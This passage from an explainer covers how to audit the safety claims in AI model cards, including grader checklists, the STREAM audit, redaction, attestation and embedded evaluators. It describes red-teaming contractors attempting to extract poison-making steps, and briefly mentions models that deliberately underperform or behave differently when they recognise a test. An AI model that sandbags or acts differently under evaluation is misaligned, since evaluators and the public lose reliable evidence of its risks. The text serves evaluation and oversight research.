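> Ten contractors wrote the 2,000 prompts from which we drew our sample. Six have doctorates in chemistry and four have at least three years' experience of attacking language models. Each wrote 200 prompts. They used the release version with all safeguards on, had no message limit and could not be banned. We asked them to obtain a usable step towards making a poison and gave them three examples, which we have not published. Each stopped after 40 hours of work, whether or not they had succeeded. We paid them $150 an hour, with no bonus for success. They did not grade any responses.

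Readers can learn much more from this than from "10 experts, 400 hours". For instance, they can work out that the contractors wrote a prompt every 12 minutes. That pace suits single questions better than long conversations in which an attacker hides the goal and approaches it gradually. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners interviewed worked only on single exchanges, although some thought longer conversations could break models that refuse a direct request. If the contractors also worked only on single exchanges, the developer's 94% would apply only to attackers who stop after one request.

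## Auditing a model card, and what audits have found

A reader who wants to check a claim in a model card needs the relevant details in one place. A developer could supply them as a one-page checklist for each important claim, much as researchers reporting medical trials submit a completed CONSORT checklist to many journals. The table shows a completed checklist for the invented study. In this version of the study, two toxicologists read every response and a third resolved their disagreements, which lowered the safe rate from 94% to 93.5%.

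| Item | The developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | Experts judged 187 of 200 high-risk responses safe (93.5%). We relied on this when we decided to release the model. We set no pass mark in advance. |
| Model | Release version, with all safeguards on |
| Prompts | Ten contractors wrote 2,000 prompts. We drew 250 of the responses at random. |
| Graders | Three toxicologists with doctorates, which we confirmed, and 8 to 20 years of laboratory experience. None has worked on chemical weapons. |
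| Independence | None is an employee. One did paid consulting for us last year. We paid $150 an hour, regardless of verdicts. |
| Instructions | "Unsafe" means containing a usable step towards making a poison. Two employees wrote the rubric and an outside toxicologist reviewed it. Graders trained for three hours and spent about 12 minutes per response. |
| Blinding | We hid the model's name, its safeguards, earlier scores and other graders' verdicts. Graders often recognised the model anyway (blinding index 0.45 for the new model, 0.35 for the old one). |
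| Grader abstentions | "Cannot judge" for 50 of the 250, including 31 outside the graders' expertise |
| Dropped responses | None |
| Refusals by the model | 120 of the 187 safe responses |
| Agreement | Of 200 responses, both graders passed 180, both failed 4 and disagreed on 16 (92% agreement, kappa 0.29). |
| Disputes | The third toxicologist, who did not see the earlier verdicts, judged 9 of the 16 unsafe. We fixed this rule before grading. |
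| Range | 74.8% safe if every abstention counts as unsafe, 94.8% if every one counts as safe |
| Records | We keep every prompt, response and verdict. We have published the rubric and the counts, but not the prompts or responses. |

Readers learn most from the rows by comparing them. The refusal row implies that the model gave a real answer only 80 times, and 13 of those answers (about one in six) contained a usable step towards a poison, even though the safe rate looks high.

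If people also took the test as a human baseline or took part in an uplift trial, the developer would need extra rows for their working conditions, how it assigned them to groups, and how many dropped out.

An outside auditor can use the same list on a card whose developer never filled one in. The auditor should check one claim at a time, since a developer may describe the people behind one test in detail and say nothing about those behind the next. For each claim, the auditor copies the wording exactly, notes the section and the date of the version, and marks each item on the list as stated, not stated or not applicable. Details that appear only in a linked paper should go in a separate column, because STREAM gives no credit for them, but someone deciding whether to believe the claim should still use them.

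### Described, traceable, repeatable

A completed checklist tells readers how the developer did the study, but they still have to trust that it reported the numbers correctly. It helps to distinguish three grades of checking:

- Described. The developer has explained the method well enough for a reader to spot its weaknesses. The completed checklist reaches this grade.
- Traceable. Someone can follow the reported number back to the data behind it. For the invented claim, an auditor would need a file with every response and every grader's verdict, and could then recount the 187 and recalculate kappa.
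- Repeatable. Outsiders can run the study again with the same prompts, rubric and model version but their own graders, and see whether they get about the same result.

Each grade catches different mistakes. An auditor can learn from a description that the graders lacked some relevant knowledge, but needs the file of verdicts to find an employee's miscount. That file would still look normal if both toxicologists had been too lenient, though new graders might notice the leniency. Repeating the study is the hardest check to arrange, because it requires the dangerous prompts and continued access to a model version that the developer may have replaced.

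A result can be repeatable and still wrong. Anyone can run a model on the original Humanity's Last Exam and get roughly the published score, but both scores are affected by the same wrong answers in the exam's key.

### The STREAM audit of three cards from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti used STREAM to check how well developers described their tests in the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards were among the most detailed of the time, so the audit covers the better end of the industry's reporting. Some other companies had published no card for their flagship model, or too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

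For each criterion, the auditors recorded the best score that any card achieved on any test. The best score was full compliance for eight of the 23 criteria, partial compliance for another eight, and no compliance for the other seven. STREAM gives half a point for partial compliance, so a hypothetical card with the best scores from all three cards would earn 12 points out of 23.

The real cards did worse, and reporting quality varied within a single card. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google met 5 of 19.

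None of the three companies gave an example question with an answer, a full account of how testers tried to get the model's best performance, or concrete results that would have changed its conclusion about risk. The last omission matters most for a safety claim, because if a developer concludes that a model is safe enough without saying what score would have led to the opposite conclusion, readers can't tell whether the test could have affected the decision. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the audit shows what companies chose to include without a checklist.

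Some of the gaps would be easy to close. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps of turning a pathogen into one. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required looking up facts or planning, or whether short answers were enough. One example, with dangerous details removed, would have answered much of this. Publishing only one would have kept the other 32 private, which matters because developers worry that published questions will end up in training data.

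Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were worrying. The auditors added human expert scores, which were already available in the papers on the tests, and found that Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. That result is much more alarming than an improvement over earlier models.

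The auditors disclose that the human experts took a harder version of one of the six tests than Gemini did, so the comparison favors the model.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

That test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Each of the three companies used a version of it. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

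The more serious problem was the answer format. For the o3 card, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio prefers one where it must identify every correct answer, and later tested o3 and its predecessor o1 that way.

| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer (OpenAI's card) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all the correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

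OpenAI's figures showed no improvement in virology from the old model to the new one, which would be reassuring in a test for dangerous capabilities, but SecureBio's showed a gain of nine percentage points. The most likely explanation is that scores on OpenAI's easier format had reached a ceiling. A model can often find the best of several options by ruling out the others, without knowing whether each one is true. The two versions of the test also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

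OpenAI did disclose the format, and it couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 card. But it didn't warn that the easier format might hide differences between models, though it had clearly explained a similar change when it turned ProtocolQA from a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one. A careful reader of the o3 card might have suspected a ceiling effect, but an outside group had to repeat the test to find the difference.

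OpenAI has since adopted the harder format. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the card for a new version of ChatGPT's models, describes 350 questions, each with four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in a thousand with ten. On a multiple-choice question with four options and one right answer, it would succeed once in four. OpenAI says that virologists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the questions, and cites a baseline for which SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts.

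### Broader surveys

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies out of 100, covers a much wider range of disclosures than STREAM. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers changed the indicators and added companies between the two editions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that any given company became more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Many of the indicators concern training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a company could score well on those and still reveal nothing about its graders.

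A newer project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), checks whether readers can trace and repeat results. Its tool gathers published results into a common format and covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, can use the tool to find that the score is for a subset called MATH-500 and that Artificial Analysis reported it.

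The tool found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the result, such as the prompt template or the limit on response length. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same results, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and developers none.

Repetition was also rare, as only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because a different prompt or a higher limit on response length can change a score. But when the developer hasn't published its settings, readers can't tell whether they explain the difference.

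The tool also compared each benchmark's documentation with a list of desirable items, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of them. This figure is harder to interpret because Reuel and colleagues rely on another system that uses a language model to extract the details from catalogues, repositories and papers. An item may be missing because the developer never published it or because the software missed it. The survey as a whole mainly covers settings and scores, so it is good evidence that benchmark results are hard to repeat, but weak evidence about how developers report the work of human graders.

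Reviews of published research fill some of that gap. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated language models for healthcare, and 56% of them, about 80, had no information on blinding. Some of those researchers may have blinded their graders without reporting it, but readers can't tell which ones. The studies were written for journals, whose reviewers could have asked about blinding. There is little reason to expect better reporting in model cards, which have no such reviewers.

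### Claims in recent cards

Several claims in OpenAI's cards from August and September 2026 depend on human or automated judgments of open-ended responses. The table records what OpenAI discloses in the section where each claim appears. "Not stated" refers only to that section, since some details are elsewhere in the card or in a paper OpenAI cites.

| Claim | Place | Who judged | Blinding | Abstentions and exclusions | Agreement |
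|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The updated GPT-5.6 Sol gains 15.6 points on HealthBench Professional | August card, section 5.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| It makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors | August card, section 6 | A language model with web access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| It matches its predecessor on disallowed content, except for gore and sexual content | August card, section 3.1.1 | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI chose conversations that existing models had handled badly | Not stated |
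| GPT-6 Astra responds at least as safely as GPT-5.6 Sol | September card, section 4.1.1 (from page 7) | Not stated | Not stated | As in the August card | Not stated |

These blanks don't mean the tests were bad. OpenAI published a separate paper on the original HealthBench that covers the physicians who wrote the criteria and how well its automated grader matched them. But a reader of the August card who doesn't follow the citations won't learn that physicians were involved, and may not realise that a model did the grading.

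Section 5.1 is much better on response length. Longer answers can satisfy more of the grading criteria, so OpenAI lowers the scores of long responses and raises those of short ones. It publishes the raw score, the average length and the size of the correction, so readers can check the arithmetic. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol's responses averaged 2,894 characters, 894 more than the length OpenAI treats as neutral. At 1.47 points per 500 extra characters, the penalty is 2.6 points, which lowers the raw score of 56.6 to the reported 54.0.

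On the main HealthBench test, OpenAI reports a gain of 3.6 points over GPT-5.5 Instant, but the raw scores rose by only 1.2. Two thirds of the reported gain therefore comes from the length correction. The correction is reasonable, and OpenAI hid nothing, but showing that a model gives similar answers in fewer words is different from showing that its answers are better.

The way OpenAI chose its safety conversations makes models hard to compare. It built the tests around cases that existing models weren't yet handling well, and it warns readers not to treat the error rates as typical of normal use. Any such selection also favours the newer model. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 10% of conversations, independently of one another. On a test made up only of the older model's failures, the newer model would score about 90% and the older one close to zero. OpenAI's tests are surely less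 extreme than this example.

OpenAI acknowledges this effect for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, explaining that it expected earlier models to refuse less often because the prompts were designed to break those models. It also had an attacking model that played no part in producing training data write half of the prompts, which is a good way to check that GPT-6 Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks.

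In the August card, OpenAI also reports a statistically significant decline in the self-harm score on a test that simulates long conversations. It says it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm during online experiments and will investigate the discrepancy. Reporting the bad score is more candid than leaving it out, but the section omits who or what judged the online conversations and how many there were. Readers would need both details to weigh the two results.

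Readers can misinterpret the role of experts in some claims. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It describes the experts as helping to improve the model, but a reader could assume that they also measured the reduction. The percentage is also relative. A 65% reduction could take the failure rate from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, so an auditor should look for the starting rate before judging how much safer the model became.

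OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 includes an unusual test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. According to a passage from the card quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Using unpublished results makes it very unlikely that the model had seen the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. The sample is also small. If each result were one question and the model got 15 right (71%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 86%. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

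Anthropic's September 2026 card covers one model in two configurations, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An auditor has to record which configuration each result belongs to, because a finding about Mythos 5.1's dangerous knowledge doesn't show what a Fable 5.1 user could obtain.

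In that card, Anthropic disclosed details about human judgement that developers often leave out. It described the people behind the RNA baseline it used for an accuracy claim and the conditions they worked under, and it reported how its chemistry experts split in their ratings for a safety claim. With only a few experts, the individual ratings are more useful than kappa. Readers can see that the panel behind the safety conclusion disagreed, and can ask what the dissenter had seen or tried.

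The STREAM audit of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a card from 2025. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 cards, lists newer Google cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026). These may fill the gaps in the 2025 card, so the audit's low score shouldn't count as evidence about Google's current practice.

### The card for a child-safety classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card, praised by outside experts, for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. Technology companies, charities and investigators use such classifiers to find images that nobody has identified before. Before this card, the makers of these systems had published very little about how well they work.

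In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praise the card for defining the classifier's categories, explaining its intended use, giving basic details of the training and test data, and showing the trade-off between missing abusive images and flagging innocent ones. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, is a co-author. An organisation that uses the classifier can apply this information directly, for instance to decide when a person should review an image.

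OpenAI also broke the results down by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal detected 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. At those rates, the classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abusive images tagged as showing Black children, roughly two and a half to four times as many as the 97 to 155 it would miss in the other groups.

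Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if the test had included only 100 images tagged as Black, the 95% confidence interval for the 61.3% would run from about 52% to 70%. The labels are a bigger source of doubt, because the figures depend on both the abuse labels and the racial tags being accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to. They also say their conclusion holds only if the test images resemble real ones.

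This card is closer to Mitchell's original idea than most cards for large language models. It covers one system with one main task, so a potential user can learn most of what they need from a few well-chosen numbers. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, too many for any developer to report this thoroughly. But a developer could report this thoroughly on a handful of important safety claims, including how the results differ between groups or types of request.

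Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. The card is still useful because it describes the test well enough for readers to see the racial gap and for other providers to compare themselves.

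The case also shows why companies hesitate to publish. OpenAI now has a documented racial disparity, while competitors whose classifiers may be worse avoid such a record by publishing nothing. An audit that only counted bad results would therefore punish the most open company. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that fear of criticism and legal liability discourages disclosure. They credit OpenAI for revealing the gap but also insist that it investigate the causes and show improvement.

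### How far to trust an audit

Auditors are evaluators too, so their qualifications, interests and agreement with one another matter. All three people who did the STREAM audit had helped create the standard. They know it well, but they have an interest in showing that it finds problems.

For most of the tests, two of the three reviewers independently compared the card with every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the disagreements and settled the few that remained by majority vote. Before publishing, they sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

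Even with a detailed rubric, they found that some subjective judgement was unavoidable. Auditors may well disagree about whether a developer described its methods "in sufficient detail", though rarely about whether it reported the number of questions. If a developer writes that its graders work at "two universities and a poison centre", one auditor might accept this as their affiliation and another might want names. Under STREAM's scoring, that disagreement could change a criterion from half a point to zero. Different auditors would probably still find a gap between Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19, but they might not reproduce a difference of one or two criteria.

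Auditors should therefore publish their agreement for each item as well as the final scores. Reuel and colleagues did something similar when they built their framework. Two reviewers independently classified 730 recommendations from 52 papers, with a kappa between 0.87 and 0.90 for the simpler categories. This agreement is high, but classifying recommendations is easier than deciding whether a company has disclosed enough.

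Long cards also make auditors more likely to mark something as missing when it's on another page. Free Systems puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, which takes nearly two hours to read at 250 words a minute, and a detail about a grader could be anywhere in it. The best protection is to let the company point to the right page, as the STREAM auditors did.

More words don't make a claim easier to check, either, unless they cover the details the claim depends on. In the health section of the August card, OpenAI uses a full paragraph and four penalty rates to explain its length correction, but none of this tells readers who judged the answers. A single row of the checklist would give them that information.

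Cards also change after publication. OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and had added six entries to its change log by September 29. In one, OpenAI said it had revised the model's HealthBench scores because of a misconfigured test. In another, it clarified which of the alignment tests it had constructed after training. Publishing the corrections is good practice, but two auditors who read the card three weeks apart could honestly report different scores. Auditors also make mistakes. Reuel and colleagues give the number of results as 101,843 in their abstract and 101,955 in their introduction, and the number of people they interviewed first as 10 and then as 12. These discrepancies don't affect their conclusions, but an audit should include a dated copy of the card and enough data for someone else to check the count.

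Much of the public scrutiny of model cards comes from independent writers, who can respond within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's November card two days after the models' release. He explained that after so many cards, his reviews now focus on what is new. This is a sensible use of a reviewer's time, but an omission repeated in every card can stop attracting attention. A fixed checklist is more tedious to apply, but it would record the omission each time.

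## Checking claims when details cannot be published

An auditor would need the file of responses and verdicts, but the developer in the invented study has a good reason not to publish it, since 13 of the responses contain a usable step towards a poison. If nobody outside the company sees the file, though, readers have to trust the developer's figure of 93.5%.

### What each reason for secrecy covers

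Developers withhold details mainly to prevent misuse, keep test questions out of training data, protect evaluators' privacy and guard trade secrets. Each reason justifies withholding only some details.

| Reason | What a developer can justify withholding | What it can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Dangerous prompts and responses, working jailbreaks, and any part of the rubric that explains why a recipe works | Who graded, what they knew, how many responses they skipped, how often they agreed, and a redacted example |
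| Test leakage | Most of the questions and the answer key | The number and type of questions, who wrote and checked the key, and a few examples |
| Evaluators' privacy | Names, and details that would identify someone in a small field | The number of graders, ranges of experience, types of employer, pay and time spent |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, computing budgets and special software used to get the best from the model | Nearly everything about the human evaluation |

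If later models train on published test questions, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. ISED, Canada's industry department, warns that releasing even part of a test is risky because developers can generate similar practice questions from it. Withholding questions helps little unless evaluators withhold a large share of the test, and they still disagree about how large that share must be.

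Sometimes the evaluator keeps details from the developer. SecureBio doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only summary statistics so that companies can't target particular questions. It also keeps another set of tasks that no outsider sees. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the unshared ones, leakage is a likely explanation.

Developers can nearly always publish graders' qualifications, blinding, abstentions and agreement, but some other details are unsafe to publish. If 10 of the 13 unsafe responses concerned one family of chemicals, publishing that would show attackers where the safeguards are weakest. The developer could publish the total and give the breakdown to an outside checker.

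Trade secrecy is the weakest reason for withholding details about graders, because a competitor gains very little from knowing that two toxicologists read each response. A developer has a better case for withholding the methods its testers used to get the best performance from a model.

### Redacted examples and attestation

A redacted example shows readers what a test is like without giving away the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues wrote one for STREAM as an illustration. The question asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen and the trait blacked out. Readers can still see the four things an answer must cover and the laboratory it may assume. They also learn that the developer cut about 600 words of procedure from the sample answer and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

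This is enough to judge what kind of skill the test measures, but not whether the missing 600 words deserved a high score. The developer also chooses the example. For the invented study, two redacted borderline responses, one that the graders passed and one that they failed, would be more useful than a typical response because they would show where the graders set the threshold for passing.

Under STREAM, developers can withhold details without losing credit if an independent party that has seen them, such as a government AI institute, provides a statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues identify some criteria for which this attestation is likely to be necessary, but developers can use it wherever they reasonably believe that publishing the details would be against the public interest.

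The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party did. It may have received a file, recounted the verdicts or had its own experts grade the responses again, and a vague statement could describe any of these. A good one for the invented claim might read:

> We gave an outside biosecurity group all 250 prompts and responses, the full rubric and every verdict. The group recounted the verdicts and confirmed our totals: 187 safe, 13 unsafe and 50 not judged. Two of its chemists then read the 80 judged responses that were not refusals, without seeing our graders' verdicts. They judged 15 unsafe, including all 13 that our graders had. We paid for the chemists' time. The group wrote its own statement, which we could not edit.

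The two extra failures would lower the safe rate from 93.5% to 92.5%. At the experts' pay and speed in the earlier examples, the second reading would cost $4,800, which is fairly cheap because the chemists can skip the 120 refusals. Readers should ask the same questions about the chemists as about the original graders, including whether they have experience with chemical weapons.

### Claims that weaken as access narrows

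Attestation gives a developer a way to support a claim it can't fully document in public. Vishwarupe and colleagues also address claims whose evidence nobody outside can see. They want the NeurIPS conference to sort safety claims into three tiers:

- Public. The developer releases the prompts, rubric, code and model version, so that anyone can rerun the test. The claim counts in full.
- Controlled. Publication would create a real risk, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The public gets a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for redactions and a statement of what the reviewers covered. The claim is strong but qualified.
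- Restricted. Even confidential review isn't feasible. The developer explains why and may mention the result as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

The claim in the invented study belongs in the controlled tier. If the developer refused to show the responses to anyone, it could still write that toxicologists had tested the model, but it could no longer cite the 93.5% as a reason for the release. This seems fair, and having to make a weaker claim gives the developer a reason to find a trustworthy reviewer.

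Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. Its main claim, based on 2,400 secret prompts, is that the model stays below a threshold for help with weapons. The panel accepts the claim with three caveats. The automated grader disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the paper's conclusion didn't allow for this error. The test didn't cover the model working as an agent, and nobody checked whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

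The first caveat could be serious. If the grader disagreed with people at the same rate on the 2,400 prompts, it would disagree on about 192 of them, enough to change the conclusion if the model was close to the threshold. Few readers could have discovered this without the panel.

The proposed panel has five to seven members, who would spend a total of 40 to 60 hours on each paper, or roughly a working day each. Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with at most five papers per conference cycle. They concede that few reviewers are qualified and that some have ties to the companies under review. Because of these ties, panel members would have to step aside if they had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years.

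Since nobody can reject a model card, a developer could put its own claim in the controlled tier and choose a friendly reviewer. The tiers would still help readers, who can ask whether outsiders have seen the evidence for a claim and give it less weight if they haven't.

### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone can't create well-founded trust in the most advanced AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It recommends that independent auditors study private information and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

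Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

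In the invented study, an auditor working at the lowest level might recount the verdicts in a file from the developer. That would catch an accidental miscount, but not the deletion of 30 unsafe responses. A more demanding auditor could interview the toxicologists and ask for their invoices, since grading the 30 deleted responses at 12 minutes each would have added six hours to each full reader's bill. To rule out a careful forgery, an auditor would need records that the developer couldn't have altered.

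Outside evaluators often have much less access than auditors would need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many can only send prompts to a model and read its output, and that they usually get days rather than weeks. Two groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, warned that its set-up for evaluating OpenAI's o3 couldn't reliably detect a model that deliberately underperformed, and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results (cited in Future of Life Institute, 2026).

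Checking human judgement requires less access to the model. An auditor can recount verdicts and recalculate agreement between raters from a spreadsheet, without studying the model's internal workings or even running it. Companies worried about model theft could therefore allow this check at little risk, if the auditor can store dangerous text securely.

### Who may publish and who may veto

An evaluator with excellent access is of little use to the public if the developer decides what the evaluator may publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, addresses this in AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for versions of the model with and without safeguards, disclosing who funded the work, never accepting payment that depends on the result, and controlling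 its own analysis. It also says in its report if it had too little access.

SecureBio also discloses which tests it ran, the software and settings it used, and which model versions it had. Its published list of disclosures doesn't specifically include human graders, so an evaluator could follow it and still omit how many people scored the responses.

Two large developers went further in late 2026 by bringing evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

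| Arrangement | What the evaluator may publish | What the developer may block |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's assessments | Its own report, where publication is appropriate | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results |
| METR at Anthropic | The results of its risk assessments | Narrow categories of sensitive detail; Anthropic has no veto over the report |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Independent findings within an agreed scope | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

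News coverage of the Anthropic arrangement stressed different parts of it. The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said the company wouldn't be able to silence the six evaluators, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic can still require redactions. Both are right, and METR's next report showed how much the redactions can matter.

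In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore couldn't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusion, which was a human judgement that not everyone on the team shared.

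Private access still gave the public useful information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version that METR read. The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but only someone who had read the private version could tell readers how close the figure was to two.

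METR has also reported on redactions. For its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and judged, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were sound. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In both reviews, METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on private evidence. Any organisation that provides an attestation could do the same.

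Evaluators can also list what they removed. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato named three kinds of redacted material, including long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that no redaction had affected the conclusions or the tone. Sato thought this kind of company review was reasonable partly because METR hadn't intended the report as formal oversight. This suggests that formal oversight would need stricter rules.

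Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the details. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but a promise a company can withdraw is much weaker than a bank examiner's legal powers.

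### What laws and official guidance require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. As enacted, it also requires them to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted material for five years.

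New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and has stricter checking requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

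These state duties mostly concern frameworks, incidents, broad risk assessments and audits. A developer could probably meet them without disclosing its graders' qualifications, whether they were blinded, how many responses they skipped or how often they agreed. The Illinois audits might expose such gaps if auditors look at individual evaluations, but an auditor could also only confirm that the company followed its own framework.

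European rules deal more directly with evaluations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. Developers that sign the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice are also expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, though Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. Appendix 3 of the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal and external validity, which roughly means that the results are sound under test conditions and hold beyond them.

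The Code comes closest to covering the four kinds of disclosure, because a developer would struggle to show that a human-graded test was valid without knowing whether its graders agreed. But this pressure is indirect, since the Code does not list grader agreement as something to report. The rules for evaluators were also unfinished in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

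The European Union and nine national governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, have begun to write shared guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes. Its first guide, *Best Practice*, covers automated evaluations. Evaluators who use automated scoring should check it against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide leaves out uplift studies, red teaming and expert assessments of a model's abilities, the evaluations that depend most on people.

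ISED's advice, part of a series by members of the network, is broader. ISED recommends three levels of detail: one for the public, one for trusted bodies such as governments, and one for the developer, who may need to know exactly how an attack worked in order to fix it. If a dataset is too dangerous to release, evaluators should still describe how they built and validated it, perhaps with made-up examples. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose the rubric they gave human graders and any conflicts of interest, but its advice doesn't specifically cover graders' qualifications, blinding, abstentions or agreement.

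Members of the network haven't settled how much evaluators should share. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists this among the open questions from one of the members' discussions, along with how flexible a reporting template should be.

### The case against mandatory checklists

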